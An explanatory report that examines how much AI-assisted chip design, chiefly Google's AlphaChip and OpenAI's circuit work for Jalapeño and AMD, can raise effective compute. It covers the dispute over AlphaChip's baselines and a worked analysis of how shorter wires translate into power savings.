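# How much AI-assisted chip design can multiply computing power, and how soon it could bring chips to their physical limits

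## The claim that AI can multiply compute by designing better chips

AI-assisted chip design uses machine learning to do some of the chip design work that engineers otherwise do with conventional software. Google uses AlphaChip to decide where to place large components, such as blocks of memory, on its AI chips, and in one of those chips the wires came out 6.2 percent shorter. OpenAI has used its language models to rewrite circuits in its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and in processors from the chip company AMD. The subject has drawn interest well beyond the semiconductor industry because AI systems train and run on chips like these.

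The argument is that more capable AI designs better chips, better chips supply more computing power (compute), and more compute yields more capable AI, which designs better chips still. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this the chip technology feedback loop and describes two others, one in which AI improves AI software and one in which AI and robots build more chips. It estimates that chip technology could improve by a factor of about a million before reaching physical limits.

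Most published gains are much smaller. In November 2026 OpenAI described its models' work on the Jalapeño chip. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports OpenAI's estimate that the changes cut the circuit area of the chip's vector units by about 13 percent and of its matrix units by about 10 percent. These units do most of the chip's arithmetic. The best result on AMD's flagship graphics processor (GPU) was a 14 percent improvement in PPA (power, performance and area combined). Gains on AMD's next flagship central processor were in single-digit percentages.

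News reports tend to overstate even these gains. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, applies the 14 percent to the whole GPU design. 凤凰网 reports that 14 percent was the maximum among certain blocks and should not be read as an equal gain for the full processor. A startup makes a much larger claim, that its AI agents designed a processor core over four times as efficient as a conventional one. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) adds that humans chose the 25 test programs used to measure efficiency, and that the agents could tune their designs on ten of them.

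A 13 percent saving in one block is compatible with a possible factor of a million, because enough small gains multiply into a large one. Calculating whether enough gains will come, and quickly enough, requires expressing them in a common unit.

### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

That unit is effective compute: computing power with credit for efficiency, so that whoever doubles the efficiency of the software or the hardware has, on this count, doubled the compute. The idea comes from work on AI software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the gain in compute efficiency times the compute that goes into training. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, hosts a forecasting framework with the same product in it, and offers an illustration: one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. To bring chips in, it helps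 to split the physical compute into two parts:

effective compute = software efficiency × hardware efficiency × power

Hardware efficiency here means arithmetic operations per joule (FLOP per joule), and power is the joules per second the chips draw. Where money is scarcer than electricity, the same formula works with operations per dollar in place of operations per joule, and dollars spent in place of power. The two versions shouldn't be mixed, because a change may improve one kind of efficiency much more than the other. For example, a smaller circuit may raise operations per dollar by making a chip cheaper, but do little for operations per joule if the chip draws almost as much power as before.

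An example with assumed round numbers shows how the factors multiply. A data centre supplies its chips with 100 megawatts, or 100 million joules per second. The chips do a trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which makes 10²⁰ operations per second. If today's software counts as 1, effective compute is also 10²⁰. Doubling the software's efficiency raises effective compute to 2 × 10²⁰. New chips that do 6 percent more operations per joule raise it to 2.12 × 10²⁰, and supplying 50 percent more power raises it to 3.18 × 10²⁰. Together, the three changes multiply effective compute by 2 × 1.06 × 1.5, whatever order they happen in.

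The 1.06 is a compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement raises effective compute for the same power or money. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, explains that a multiplier of 2 lets a developer spend $5 million to reach a coding test score that used to cost $10 million. A multiplier of 1.06 would reduce the $10 million to about $9.4 million. Amodei counts new generations of hardware among the sources of compute multipliers. He also says that developers spend as much as before, or more, to get a more capable model rather than keeping the savings.

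He calls multipliers of about 1.2 small and says that every leading AI company finds them frequently. He puts medium ones at about 2 and says that one of about 10 occasionally turns up. A 6 percent gain in hardware is smaller than even his small multipliers. It takes 12 such gains to double effective compute and about 40 to increase it tenfold.

Multipliers are less reliable for software than for hardware. Epoch AI points out that the value of a better algorithm can depend on how much compute the developer uses. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. In hardware, an extra operation per joule is an extra operation at any scale. But a percentage improvement in one part of a chip does not translate directly into a compute multiplier.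 For example, shortening wires by 6.2 percent does not multiply computing power by 1.062, and shrinking a matrix unit by 10 percent does not multiply it by 1.10.

### A higher level or a faster pace

Suppose that an AI-designed chip really does earn a multiplier of 1.06. What follows depends on whether this happens once or keeps happening.

A one-off gain of 6 percent makes every later chip 6 percent better than it would have been, but the lead never grows. A lasting increase in the rate of progress can give the same lead at first, but that lead grows with each generation. The table below compares a 6 percent gain from AI in the first new generation only with a further 6 percent gain in every generation. It assumes, for illustration, that chips double in efficiency every two years without AI.

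| Years from now | Without AI | 6 percent once | 6 percent in every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.49 |
| 10 | 32.0 | 33.9 | 42.8 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,085 | 1,834 |

After two years no observer could tell the two cases apart, and two years is about as much history as most of the recent announcements have. After twenty, the one-off gain is still worth 6 percent and the repeated one is worth 79. Put in terms of time, the one-off gain makes each level of efficiency arrive two months early, forever. That is worth having, and it is a very different thing from an explosion. (A third case, in which AI's contribution itself grows from one generation to the next because better chips make for better AI designers, is the one that the feedback argument needs.)

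The two months can be compared with the pace of software progress. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency in AI training rises about tenfold a year, though the data are poor and the range runs from 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, software delivers a 6 percent gain every nine days. At twofold, it takes a month. Anywhere in that range, a single hardware gain of this size is small, but a steady series of them could matter.

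Announcements often mix claims about level with claims about pace. OpenAI's 14 percent for AMD is a claim about level, but OpenAI also said, as 凤凰网 reports, that the work fitted about a year of ordinary design progress into less than five months. That pace would matter far more than the 14 percent if it held for chip after chip, but one episode can't establish that it would. The AMD blocks were already highly optimised, which is evidence of the models' skill. They may still have contained a limited set of savings that engineers had never had time to look for, in which case the pace would slow once those were used up.

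### From architecture to finished chip

A gain at one stage of developing a chip can shrink or vanish at the next. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the process into thirteen stages. EDA stands for electronic design automation, the software that engineers use throughout. A multiplier, a small circuit that AI chips contain in great numbers, can illustrate the main stages.

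Planning and architecture come first. Engineers decide what the chip is for, how many arithmetic units it should have, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves between the two. Later improvements to the multipliers can't make up for a poor choice at this stage, such as too little memory to keep them busy.

Next, engineers write the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do on each tick of the chip's clock. The RTL for the multiplier specifies how it combines the digits of two numbers and how many ticks it may take. OpenAI's models worked at this stage, and one of their rewrites for Jalapeño made a multiplier about 15 percent smaller and cut its delay from two ticks to one. Wong and colleagues say that only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL in most modern chips of this complexity is custom work, and the rest consists of blocks licensed from other firms.

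Synthesis turns the RTL into logic gates. A program picks them from a library of ready-made cells, looking for a combination that is fast enough, small enough and uses little enough power. The area figures for Jalapeño's multiplier come from this stage, before the gates have positions on the chip.

Placement determines where each component goes on the chip. The large blocks, such as memories, are placed first, and AlphaChip handles this step. Other software then arranges the millions of small cells around them to keep the total length of the connections short while leaving room for the wires. Routing then draws the wires through layers of metal above the transistors, with up to 19 layers in a high-performance AI processor. On advanced chips, signals lose more time in the wires than in the gates, so a multiplier that looked fast after synthesis can be slow if it is placed far from its data.

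Engineers verify the design throughout this process. They simulate the RTL on millions of inputs or prove mathematically that it behaves correctly, and after each translation they check that the gates still match the code. Wong and colleagues estimate that verification takes up to 70 percent of the effort in a project. AI is therefore most likely to save time in verification, but even a large saving there could leave the chip no faster.

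Once the design passes its final checks, the company sends the layout to the factory. This step, called tape-out, ends design and begins manufacturing. The factory makes masks, which carry the pattern of the circuits, and then puts silicon wafers through thousands of processing steps. The first chips come back after roughly two to four months, and engineers package and test them. The first version rarely goes into volume production, so output usually starts to rise only after engineers have made corrections. Those corrections can require new masks, and a full set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars.

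Manufacturing also limits what designers can do. The factory's process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, determines how small and efficient the transistors are, although the largest customers help to shape it. The distinction between design and manufacturing matters for the feedback argument because Forethought defines chip technology broadly enough to include both. Its loop includes research at TSMC, which manufactures chips, and at ASML, which builds the lithography machines that print them. A factory can often start making a new design immediately, but an improvement from ASML takes effect only after the machines have been built and installed. The results from Google, OpenAI and AMD all concern design, the faster part of the loop, while the factor of a million is an estimate for chip technology as a whole.

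Some of AI's contribution to design work will also only offset the growing effort that each leading chip requires. According to Wong and colleagues, chip complexity grows by roughly 50 percent a year, while designers' productivity grows by only about 20 percent. At those rates, the effort needed to design a leading chip rises by a quarter every year and doubles in about three years.

### Questions to put to an announcement

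The following steps estimate how much an AI-designed chip adds to effective compute. Each step uses the result of the one before it.

1. What did the designers measure, and against what baseline? The baseline is the design, tool or human team that the new result has to beat. OpenAI also had its models write small processor cores from a specification, and they scored higher there than when they improved existing cores. But OpenAI itself cautioned that a model could leave out features such as performance counters, which makes a high score easier to get.

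2. What is the gain worth for the whole chip? If matrix units fill 30 percent of a chip (an assumption), making them 10 percent smaller frees 3 percent of its area.

3. How much of it is due to AI? The largest chip companies get up to 15 percent better PPA from custom cell libraries that they engineer with TSMC, Wong and colleagues report, so a gain of 14 percent does not by itself reveal who or what produced it. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, a Berkeley researcher says there is "still a lot of human guidance".

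4. How much do new chips improve anyway, and how much of that comes from design? If a chip is twice as efficient as its predecessor and AI supplied a factor of 1.06, everything else supplied 1.89.

5. When does the gain reach working data centres, and how many of them? OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half for Jalapeño, according to Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, but the factory still needs its months. And if chips that are 10 percent more efficient draw a fifth of all the power, total compute rises by 2 percent.

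6. How much room is left? Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) cites an estimate of about 200-fold for the present kind of chip, which is enough for some 90 successive gains of 6 percent.

7. Does the gain recur, and does each one bring the next one closer? A company that announces a second and a third AI-designed chip, each with a fresh gain over what its engineers would have managed alone, has begun to answer this. A single chip can't, however good it is.

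## What a 6.2 percent cut in wire length measures

Google's 6.2 percent figure comes from Trillium, the sixth generation of the tensor processing unit (TPU), the AI chip Google designs for its own data centres. AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of Trillium, and their wires were on average 6.2 percent shorter than in layouts by Google's engineers. The significance of this reduction depends on what AlphaChip tries to minimise, how one measures wire length, and above all how the engineers' layouts compare with what other software could have produced. Researchers have argued about that comparison for more than four years.

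### How AlphaChip places components

A chip has dozens of blocks, which are modules such as memory controllers and compute units, and AlphaChip works on one at a time. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) tested it on TPU blocks, each with up to a few hundred macros (large components, mainly memories) and millions of standard cells (small logic gates). AlphaChip places only the macros and leaves the cells to a commercial tool.

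The method is reinforcement learning, in which a neural network makes many attempts at a task, gets a score for each, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring choices become more likely. Here each attempt is one complete layout, which the network builds one macro at a time, starting with the largest.

Before each move, the network receives the netlist, the size and type of the components, the positions of the macros already on the chip and the identity of the next macro. It then places that macro at the centre of one cell of a grid, which averaged about 30 rows by 30 columns in the experiments. To choose the cell, the network gives every grid cell a probability, and the software rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or overfill the area, then picks one of the rest at random, weighted by those probabilities. Once all the macros are placed, a simpler program arranges the standard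 cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters. This program treats the circuit as a system of springs, according to Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Only then does the network get a reward:

reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how full the most crowded wiring areas are, density measures how tightly the components sit, and λ and γ are weights. The reward is zero for every move before the last. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists inefficient learning among AlphaChip's weaknesses. The late reward helps explain why, because a bad position for the first macro shows up only in the score of the finished layout, mixed with the effects of a hundred other moves.

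The reward is a quick estimate, or proxy, because a commercial tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a layout properly, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of scored layouts. The formula doesn't include power or timing, and Mirhoseini and colleagues rely on shorter wires to improve both.

Most placement programs start from scratch on every block, but AlphaChip is first trained on earlier blocks, a step called pre-training. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained part of the network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts of five TPU blocks. They then trained the whole network on 20 blocks for 48 hours, and finally on each new block for at most six hours. On Ariane, a small open-source processor, the pre-trained network reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch. For a new TPU, the pre-training blocks come from earlier generations, according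 to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

### Half-perimeter wirelength

Since routing comes after placement, placement programs have to estimate the length of the wires. They take the circuit net by net, a net being a set of points (pins) that a wire must join. For each net they find the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its pins, and add its width to its height. This is half the rectangle's perimeter, hence half-perimeter wirelength, or HPWL:

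HPWL = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

Suppose a net joins a memory at (2, 1) to two gates at (5, 7) and (9, 3), in micrometres. The x values run from 2 to 9 and the y values from 1 to 7, so the HPWL is 7 + 6 = 13 micrometres. Moving the memory one micrometre to the right reduces it to 12, a cut of 7.7 percent. Moving the gate at (5, 7) one micrometre to the right leaves the HPWL unchanged, because the rectangle stays the same. A placement program adds up the HPWLs of all the nets in a block and searches for positions that make the total small.

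Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, and for two or three pins the HPWL equals the shortest length of wire that can join them. With more pins it can be too low. Four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 10 have an HPWL of 20, but joining them takes at least 30. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore multiply each net's HPWL by a factor that grows with the number of pins. Real wires can be longer still, because some have to detour around crowded areas. Markov, who is otherwise AlphaChip's sharpest critic, agrees in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that total HPWL tracks the length of the finished wires reasonably well. But total HPWL gives every net the same importance, while a chip's clock speed depends on its slowest paths.

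### What Google has published

Google DeepMind announced in September 2024 that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with 3.2 percent less wire than human experts, and 25 blocks of Trillium with 6.2 percent less, according to The Decoder. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that AlphaChip also placed 15 blocks in the v5p, which came between those two chips, and seven in Axion, Google's general-purpose processor. It says the v5e layouts taped out in August 2020 and the Trillium layouts in October 2022, so the 6.2 percent figure comes from design work that is now four years old.

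Google has published no comparable figure for any later TPU, so it is unknown whether the rise from 3.2 to 6.2 percent continued. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* credits AlphaChip with "superior layouts" but gives no percentage. Google brought out four new TPU systems in 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*), so the published figures are well behind the current hardware.

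AlphaChip's results also vary from block to block, which an average doesn't show. Guadarrama's *Circuit Training*, a set of slides from Google's research side, describes a trial on 37 blocks of the TPU v5. AlphaChip's layouts were better than the human experts' on 26 blocks, equal on 7 and worse on 4. Engineers who can choose will keep the winning layouts and use their own for the rest, so an average over only the blocks that AlphaChip placed leaves out its failures. As an illustration, if the 26 winning layouts had 6 percent less wire and the engineers used their own layouts for the other 11 blocks, the saving over all 37 would be 4.2 percent, assuming that the blocks contain equal amounts of wire. Google hasn't said whether it chose Trillium's 25 blocks in this way.

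Google DeepMind gives no figures for power, clock speed or area, and no range around the average. It also doesn't say what share of the chip the 25 blocks cover, or whether the 6.2 percent refers to HPWL or to routed wires. Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* notes that Google uses AlphaChip for a limited set of blocks and that people still do most of the design work. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results, they didn't supply any.

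Power and timing figures have to come from the five TPU blocks in Mirhoseini and colleagues. They compared AlphaChip's layouts with those that Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU, over several months and with commercial tools, and with layouts by RePlAce, a free academic program. The table gives the wirelengths in metres and AlphaChip's difference from each baseline.

| Block | Engineers | RePlAce | AlphaChip | Against engineers | Against RePlAce |
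|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.12 | 52.14 | 51.29 | +0.3% | −1.6% |
| 2 | 62.92 | 61.07 | 59.11 | −6.1% | −3.2% |
| 3 | 20.74 | 18.84 | 20.80 | +0.3% | +10.4% |
| 4 | 29.16 | 27.37 | 28.50 | −2.3% | +4.1% |
| 5 | 37.99 | 31.83 | 36.59 | −3.7% | +15.0% |
| Total | 201.93 | 191.25 | 196.29 | −2.8% | +2.6% |

So AlphaChip used 2.8 percent less wire than the engineers and 2.6 percent more than RePlAce. Mirhoseini and colleagues had good reason to rank RePlAce last even though it used the least wire. They judged its layouts for the first three blocks unusable because the wiring was too crowded or the signals arrived too late.

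Power didn't follow wirelength either. In blocks 1 and 3, AlphaChip's layouts had slightly longer wires than the engineers' but drew less power, while in blocks 4 and 5 they had shorter wires but drew more. Only block 2 improved on both, and its 12 percent drop in power accounts for most of the 3.8 percent total saving. Timing improved in all five blocks, with the latest signal less late than in the engineers' layout. These are small samples from an early version of AlphaChip, but they are the only figures of this kind its developers have published comparing its layouts with those of TPU engineers.

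### The dispute over the baselines

Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with some layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the improvements, and now and then accepts a change for the worse so as not to get stuck. Its layouts came out with 14.4 percent more wire and 24.1 percent more congestion than AlphaChip's. (Google still found a use for it. In an early production TPU, a round of annealing after AlphaChip shortened the wires by another 1 percent or so.)

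Critics replied that the annealing was a weak version, and Markov relies on two sets of experiments to support this. In the first, a second team at Google gave annealing more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and it then typically beat the reinforcement learning in less time. Google declined to publish the team's paper. In the second, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, ran Google's public code on open processor designs, and both annealing and a commercial placer did better (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023).

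Markov adds that nobody outside Google can test the TPU blocks, and that Google has reported no improvement in chip metrics for any specific production chip. He suspects Google of "dogfooding", or using an in-house method even where it is inferior. A company can accept mediocre layouts for the many blocks that don't limit a chip's speed.

Goldie and colleagues find that last idea absurd. They write that the TPU is a project worth billions, and that its engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts even after these were beating human ones. They also dispute that the San Diego group tested AlphaChip at all, because the group skipped the practice. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, on a version that has never seen a game. They add that the group used 26 parallel processes to collect experience instead of the original 512, used 8 graphics processors instead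 of 16, and stopped training too early. Its designs were also in 45- and 12-nanometre technology, where wiring problems differ from those at 7 nanometres and below. They say an internal committee had found that the unpublished Google paper's data didn't support its conclusions.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he was an author of the unpublished paper he cites. *The False Dawn* (Markov 2023), an earlier version of the critique, presents that paper as one of two separate evaluations of AlphaChip. Kahng, whose group did the other evaluation, is the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs that Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleagues claimed to have beaten with AlphaChip. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence. *Nature*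 investigated the AlphaChip paper and did not retract it, but published an addendum in September 2024.

### The second round of tests

The San Diego group then repeated its tests with most of the objections in mind. A journal accepted the result, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. Cheng and colleagues used a version of AlphaChip that Google had since released, already trained on 20 TPU blocks. They raised the number of collecting processes to 256, doubled the length of training, and added designs in 7-nanometre technology, including Google's public version of Ariane. On that block their run of AlphaChip scored 0.761, where lower is better, against 0.787 for Google's published reference run, which makes it hard to argue that they don't know how to run it.

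Their results support part of the complaint about practice, since they show that the first round tested AlphaChip at a disadvantage. On BlackParrot, a four-core processor, the practised version's layouts used 16 to 31 percent less wire than the unpractised version's, depending on the technology. On two other large designs, only the practised version produced a usable result.

But even with practice, AlphaChip used more wire than commercial software. Cheng and colleagues fully routed layouts of three processor designs in each of three technologies. In all nine cases, the placer from Cadence, a large design-software company, used 9 to 34 percent less wire than AlphaChip. In six of them, the signals' total lateness was also lower with Cadence's placer. On one version of BlackParrot, AlphaChip took the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, and Cadence's placer took fewer than three. Wire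 length was a poor guide to power even in these layouts. In the case where Cadence's placer used 34 percent less wire, the circuit drew only 5 percent less power.

The other baselines came closer to AlphaChip's results. Improved annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, but AlphaChip had less total lateness in six. Human experts, who spent under 12 hours on each design, also used less wire than AlphaChip in seven cases.

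The reward may be part of the explanation. It is based on a combined cost of wirelength, congestion and density. With the weights that Cheng and colleagues used, congestion and density dominate this cost on Google's Ariane block, and wirelength makes up only 12 percent. AlphaChip clearly beat Cadence's placer on the combined cost but needed 26 percent more wire. The cost is also a weak predictor of the finished circuit's quality. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by cost and by final quality. Their rank correlations imply that, of any two layouts, the one with the lower cost had shorter finished wires about 70 percent of the time, but better total timing only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. Goldie and colleagues replied to a similar finding in the first round that a weak proxy can still train a strong system, as guessing the next word does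 for language models. That is true in general, but the training did not produce a strong system in these tests.

The second round did not support one of the critics' points. AlphaChip's preparatory step used rough component positions from a commercial tool, and Markov argued that this hidden help improved key results by 7 to 10 percent. Goldie and colleagues removed the positions on one TPU block and saw no loss. Cheng and colleagues, using the newer code, now also find very similar results with and without them.

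The tests may have put AlphaChip at a disadvantage. The version Google released was trained on TPU blocks, but the test designs are general-purpose processors. Google uses AlphaChip on new TPU blocks after training it on old ones, where the training should carry over better. Cheng and colleagues also kept the original spring-based program for placing standard cells because they wanted to test the 2021 method, although Google now recommends a better program. Their procedure synthesised each circuit around macro positions from Cadence's placer before running the other methods, which may favour Cadence. That can't fully explain Cadence's lead, however, because its placer still used about a fifth less wire on the Ariane circuit, which Google supplied ready-made.

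Google has made one direct comparison with commercial placers on its own blocks. Goldie and colleagues report that in May 2020 engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had made which layout. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another it won 15, lost 1 and tied 4. Unlike most claims in this field, these results come from a blind comparison on the right blocks. But Goldie and colleagues don't name the tools, because the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons, and a count of wins doesn't show whether the margin was half a percent or ten. Goldie and colleagues also object that Cheng and colleagues, the San Diego group, compared AlphaChip with software released years later. On one design, though, the San Diego group also ran the 2019 version of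 Cadence's placer, and its wires were 13 percent shorter than AlphaChip's.

AlphaChip probably helped Google's engineers. They used it for more blocks in each of three TPU generations, and it is hard to believe they did so only to support a research paper. The evidence that it beats good commercial tools is much weaker. Google's evidence is an internal ranking from six years ago, and in the tests that outsiders can repeat, AlphaChip did substantially worse than those tools, though on designs unlike Google's.

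### One layout, five baselines

The San Diego results for Google's Ariane block show that the percentage difference in wire length for a single layout can vary widely depending on which layout it is compared with. The practised AlphaChip produced a layout with an estimated 938,528 micrometres of wire, a little under a metre. The table compares that layout with five others of the same circuit.

| Baseline | Its wire (micrometres) | AlphaChip's wire compared with it |
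|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip without practice | 958,137 | 2.0% shorter |
| RePlAce | 952,429 | 1.5% shorter |
| Human expert | 931,105 | 0.8% longer |
| Improved annealing | 804,228 | 16.7% longer |
| Cadence's placer | 745,370 | 25.9% longer |

An announcement could truthfully quote the first row and a critic the last.

Which row matters depends on the question. Google's engineers are the right baseline for measuring how much better Trillium is than the chip Google would otherwise have made, because their layouts would probably have gone into that chip. The 6.2 percent cut measures that improvement for the wires of 25 blocks. Measuring how much AI adds to what chip design could achieve without it requires comparison with the best layout that engineers and conventional software can produce with the same time and money. Nobody has published that comparison for a Trillium block.

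The missing comparison with a good commercial placer could show that AlphaChip's gain was much smaller, or that it was a loss. If the engineers' layout of a block has 100 metres of wire, AlphaChip's has 93.8. If the placer could have reduced the engineers' layout to 95 metres, AlphaChip's gain over the best alternative is 1.3 percent. If the placer could have reached 92 metres, AlphaChip's layout has 2 percent more wire than Google could have had without it.

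## From shorter wires and smaller circuits to a better chip

Suppose AlphaChip did reduce the wire in Trillium's 25 blocks by 6.2 percent. Google gains computing power from this only if the chip does more operations per joule or per dollar. Gates, memories and links to other chips also use energy, so the value of the shorter wires depends on how much of the chip's energy the wires use.

### Switching power

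A chip represents a 1 by charging a wire up to the supply voltage and a 0 by draining it. Each time a signal goes up and down again, the energy that charged the wire and the gates attached to it turns into heat. The power a chip uses in this way is

P = α × C × V² × f

C is the capacitance of the circuit, meaning the charge it takes to raise all the wires and gates by one volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of clock ticks per second. The activity factor, α, is the fraction of the circuit that charges and discharges on a given tick. It is about 10 percent in practical devices, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). A large AI chip might have a capacitance of 4 millionths of a farad, a supply of 0.8 volts and 1.8 billion ticks per second. Its power would then be 0.1 × 0.000004 × 0.8² × 1.8 billion, or about 460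 watts.

Chips also leak some current when nothing is switching, but switching usually uses most of the power. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), Tingbo He of the Chinese company Huawei puts switching at roughly 90 percent of a phone chip's power in everyday use.

Shorter wires reduce C. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 trillionths of a farad per centimetre, so a wire that is 6.2 percent shorter has about 6.2 percent less capacitance. Ho and colleagues find that capacitance per centimetre has not improved meaningfully in one or two decades. Over time, transistors have needed less energy as they shrank, while the total length of wire on a chip has grown, so wires have come to use a large share of the power.

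### The share rule

A saving in one component counts only in proportion to that component's share of the total:

saving for the chip = saving in the component × the component's share of the chip's power

A chip that needs a fraction s less power for the same work does 1/(1 − s) times as much work per joule. If the shortened wires used all of the chip's energy, s would be 0.062 and the compute multiplier would be 1/(1 − 0.062), or about 1.07.

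A more realistic estimate assumes that wires use half of the switching power in the logic, that logic uses 60 percent of the chip's power, and that AlphaChip's 25 blocks contain half of the logic. The saving is then 0.062 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.9 percent, and the multiplier is 1.009.

Only the first of those shares has much evidence behind it. *Interconnect-Power Dissipation in a Microprocessor* (Magen, Kolodny and colleagues, 2004) found that wires used just over half of the switching power in an Intel processor with 77 million transistors, and gates used 34 percent. That chip is more than twenty years old, but *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017) also puts the wires' share above half. Ho and colleagues think wires probably dominate now, and Tingbo He agrees about modern phone chips.

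The one measurement on a graphics processor is much lower. *Measuring and Modeling On-chip Interconnect Power on Real Hardware* tested 22 applications on an AMD chip and found that wires used at most 14 percent of the switching power. It measured the energy used to move data over a distance, so it probably leaves out many of the short wires inside each circuit, which AlphaChip's layouts also affect. If wires use 14 percent of the switching power instead of half, the saving for the whole chip falls from 0.9 to about 0.3 percent.

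The other two shares, 60 percent and one half, remain assumptions, because Google has published neither.

### Wire and power in finished layouts

A more direct way to estimate the power saved by shorter wires is to compare the wire length and power of several finished layouts of the same circuit. The San Diego tests make this possible, and the table uses the fully routed 45-nanometre layouts by Cheng and colleagues. The last column scales each result down to a 6.2 percent cut in wire length, on the assumption that power changes in proportion.

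| Circuit | Layouts compared | Wire | Power | Power saved by 6.2% less wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot | AlphaChip with practice against without | −30.6% | −5.2% | 1.1% |
| BlackParrot | Cadence's placer against practised AlphaChip | −30.2% | −3.1% | 0.6% |
| Ariane | Improved annealing against human expert | −15.1% | −0.6% | 0.2% |
| Ariane | Cadence's placer against human expert | −13.3% | +2.4% | none |

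These savings are for the circuit alone. If such circuits use 30 percent of a chip's power, as in the example above, the chip saves between zero and 0.3 percent. Wires may well matter more in a modern TPU than in these test designs. Still, the measured savings are all well below the 3.1 percent that the circuit would save if wires used half its power and shrank evenly.

Google's own blocks show the same loose connection between wire length and power. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early version of the AlphaChip paper, reports a TPU block on which RePlAce's layout used 16 percent less wire than the engineers' layout but the same amount of power. On the one block where AlphaChip reduced both wire and power, its layout also took up 16 percent less area, so the shorter wires probably don't explain all the power saving.

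This is partly because gates and memories need much the same energy wherever they sit, and partly because total wirelength counts all wires equally, though some are far busier than others. In the Intel processor, about 10 percent of the wires used 90 percent of the power. Clock wires made up about 4 percent of the total length, but the clock, including the gates that drive it, took about 40 percent of the switching power.

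In 2004, without AI, Magen and colleagues targeted the busy wires instead. They changed an ordinary routing program to give the most power-hungry wires the shortest routes and to leave more space around the clock wires, which lowers their capacitance. Then they shrank the gates that drove those wires. They estimated that this saved an average of 14 percent of the switching power across five blocks, without reducing speed or adding area. Their result suggests that an AI system with a better objective could save much more power than AlphaChip's wirelength figures imply, although conventional software could use the same objective. Researchers keep reporting wirelength partly because, as *See it to Place it* (2026) explains, many academic test circuits lack the data that timing and power analysis require.

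### Using the time saved to lower the voltage

The estimates so far hold the voltage fixed. Shorter wires can improve a chip by more than these estimates because signals also get through them faster. The slowest signal has to arrive before the next clock tick. Wires account for more than half of the delay on the slowest paths, according to *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications*. For long wires with amplifying gates along the way, the delay is proportional to the length. If wires cause half the delay on the slowest paths, making those wires 6.2 percent shorter gets signals there 3.1 percent sooner.

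Engineers can use the time saved in two ways. They can run the clock about 3 percent faster, which gives more operations per second from the same silicon, and so more operations per dollar. A faster clock does little for operations per joule, because power and operations per second both rise in proportion to clock frequency. Alternatively, they can keep the clock speed the same and lower the supply voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, but the time saved allows for the slower switching.

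The second choice saves more energy because power depends on the square of the voltage. A rough assumption is that each 1 percent cut in voltage reduces speed by 1 percent. The voltage can then fall by 3.1 percent, which reduces V² by 6.1 percent. With 3.1 percent less capacitance as well, the circuits AlphaChip placed use 0.969 × 0.939 = 0.91 times as much power as before, a saving of 9 percent. The chip as a whole saves 2.7 percent instead of 0.9 percent, which raises the multiplier from 1.009 to 1.028.

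This works only if the wires on the slowest paths get shorter. In the Ariane tests, the annealing layout used 15 percent less wire than the human expert's but had two and a half times as much total lateness, so it had no spare time that would allow a lower voltage. Many blocks may also share one supply, and then the slowest block sets the voltage for all of them.

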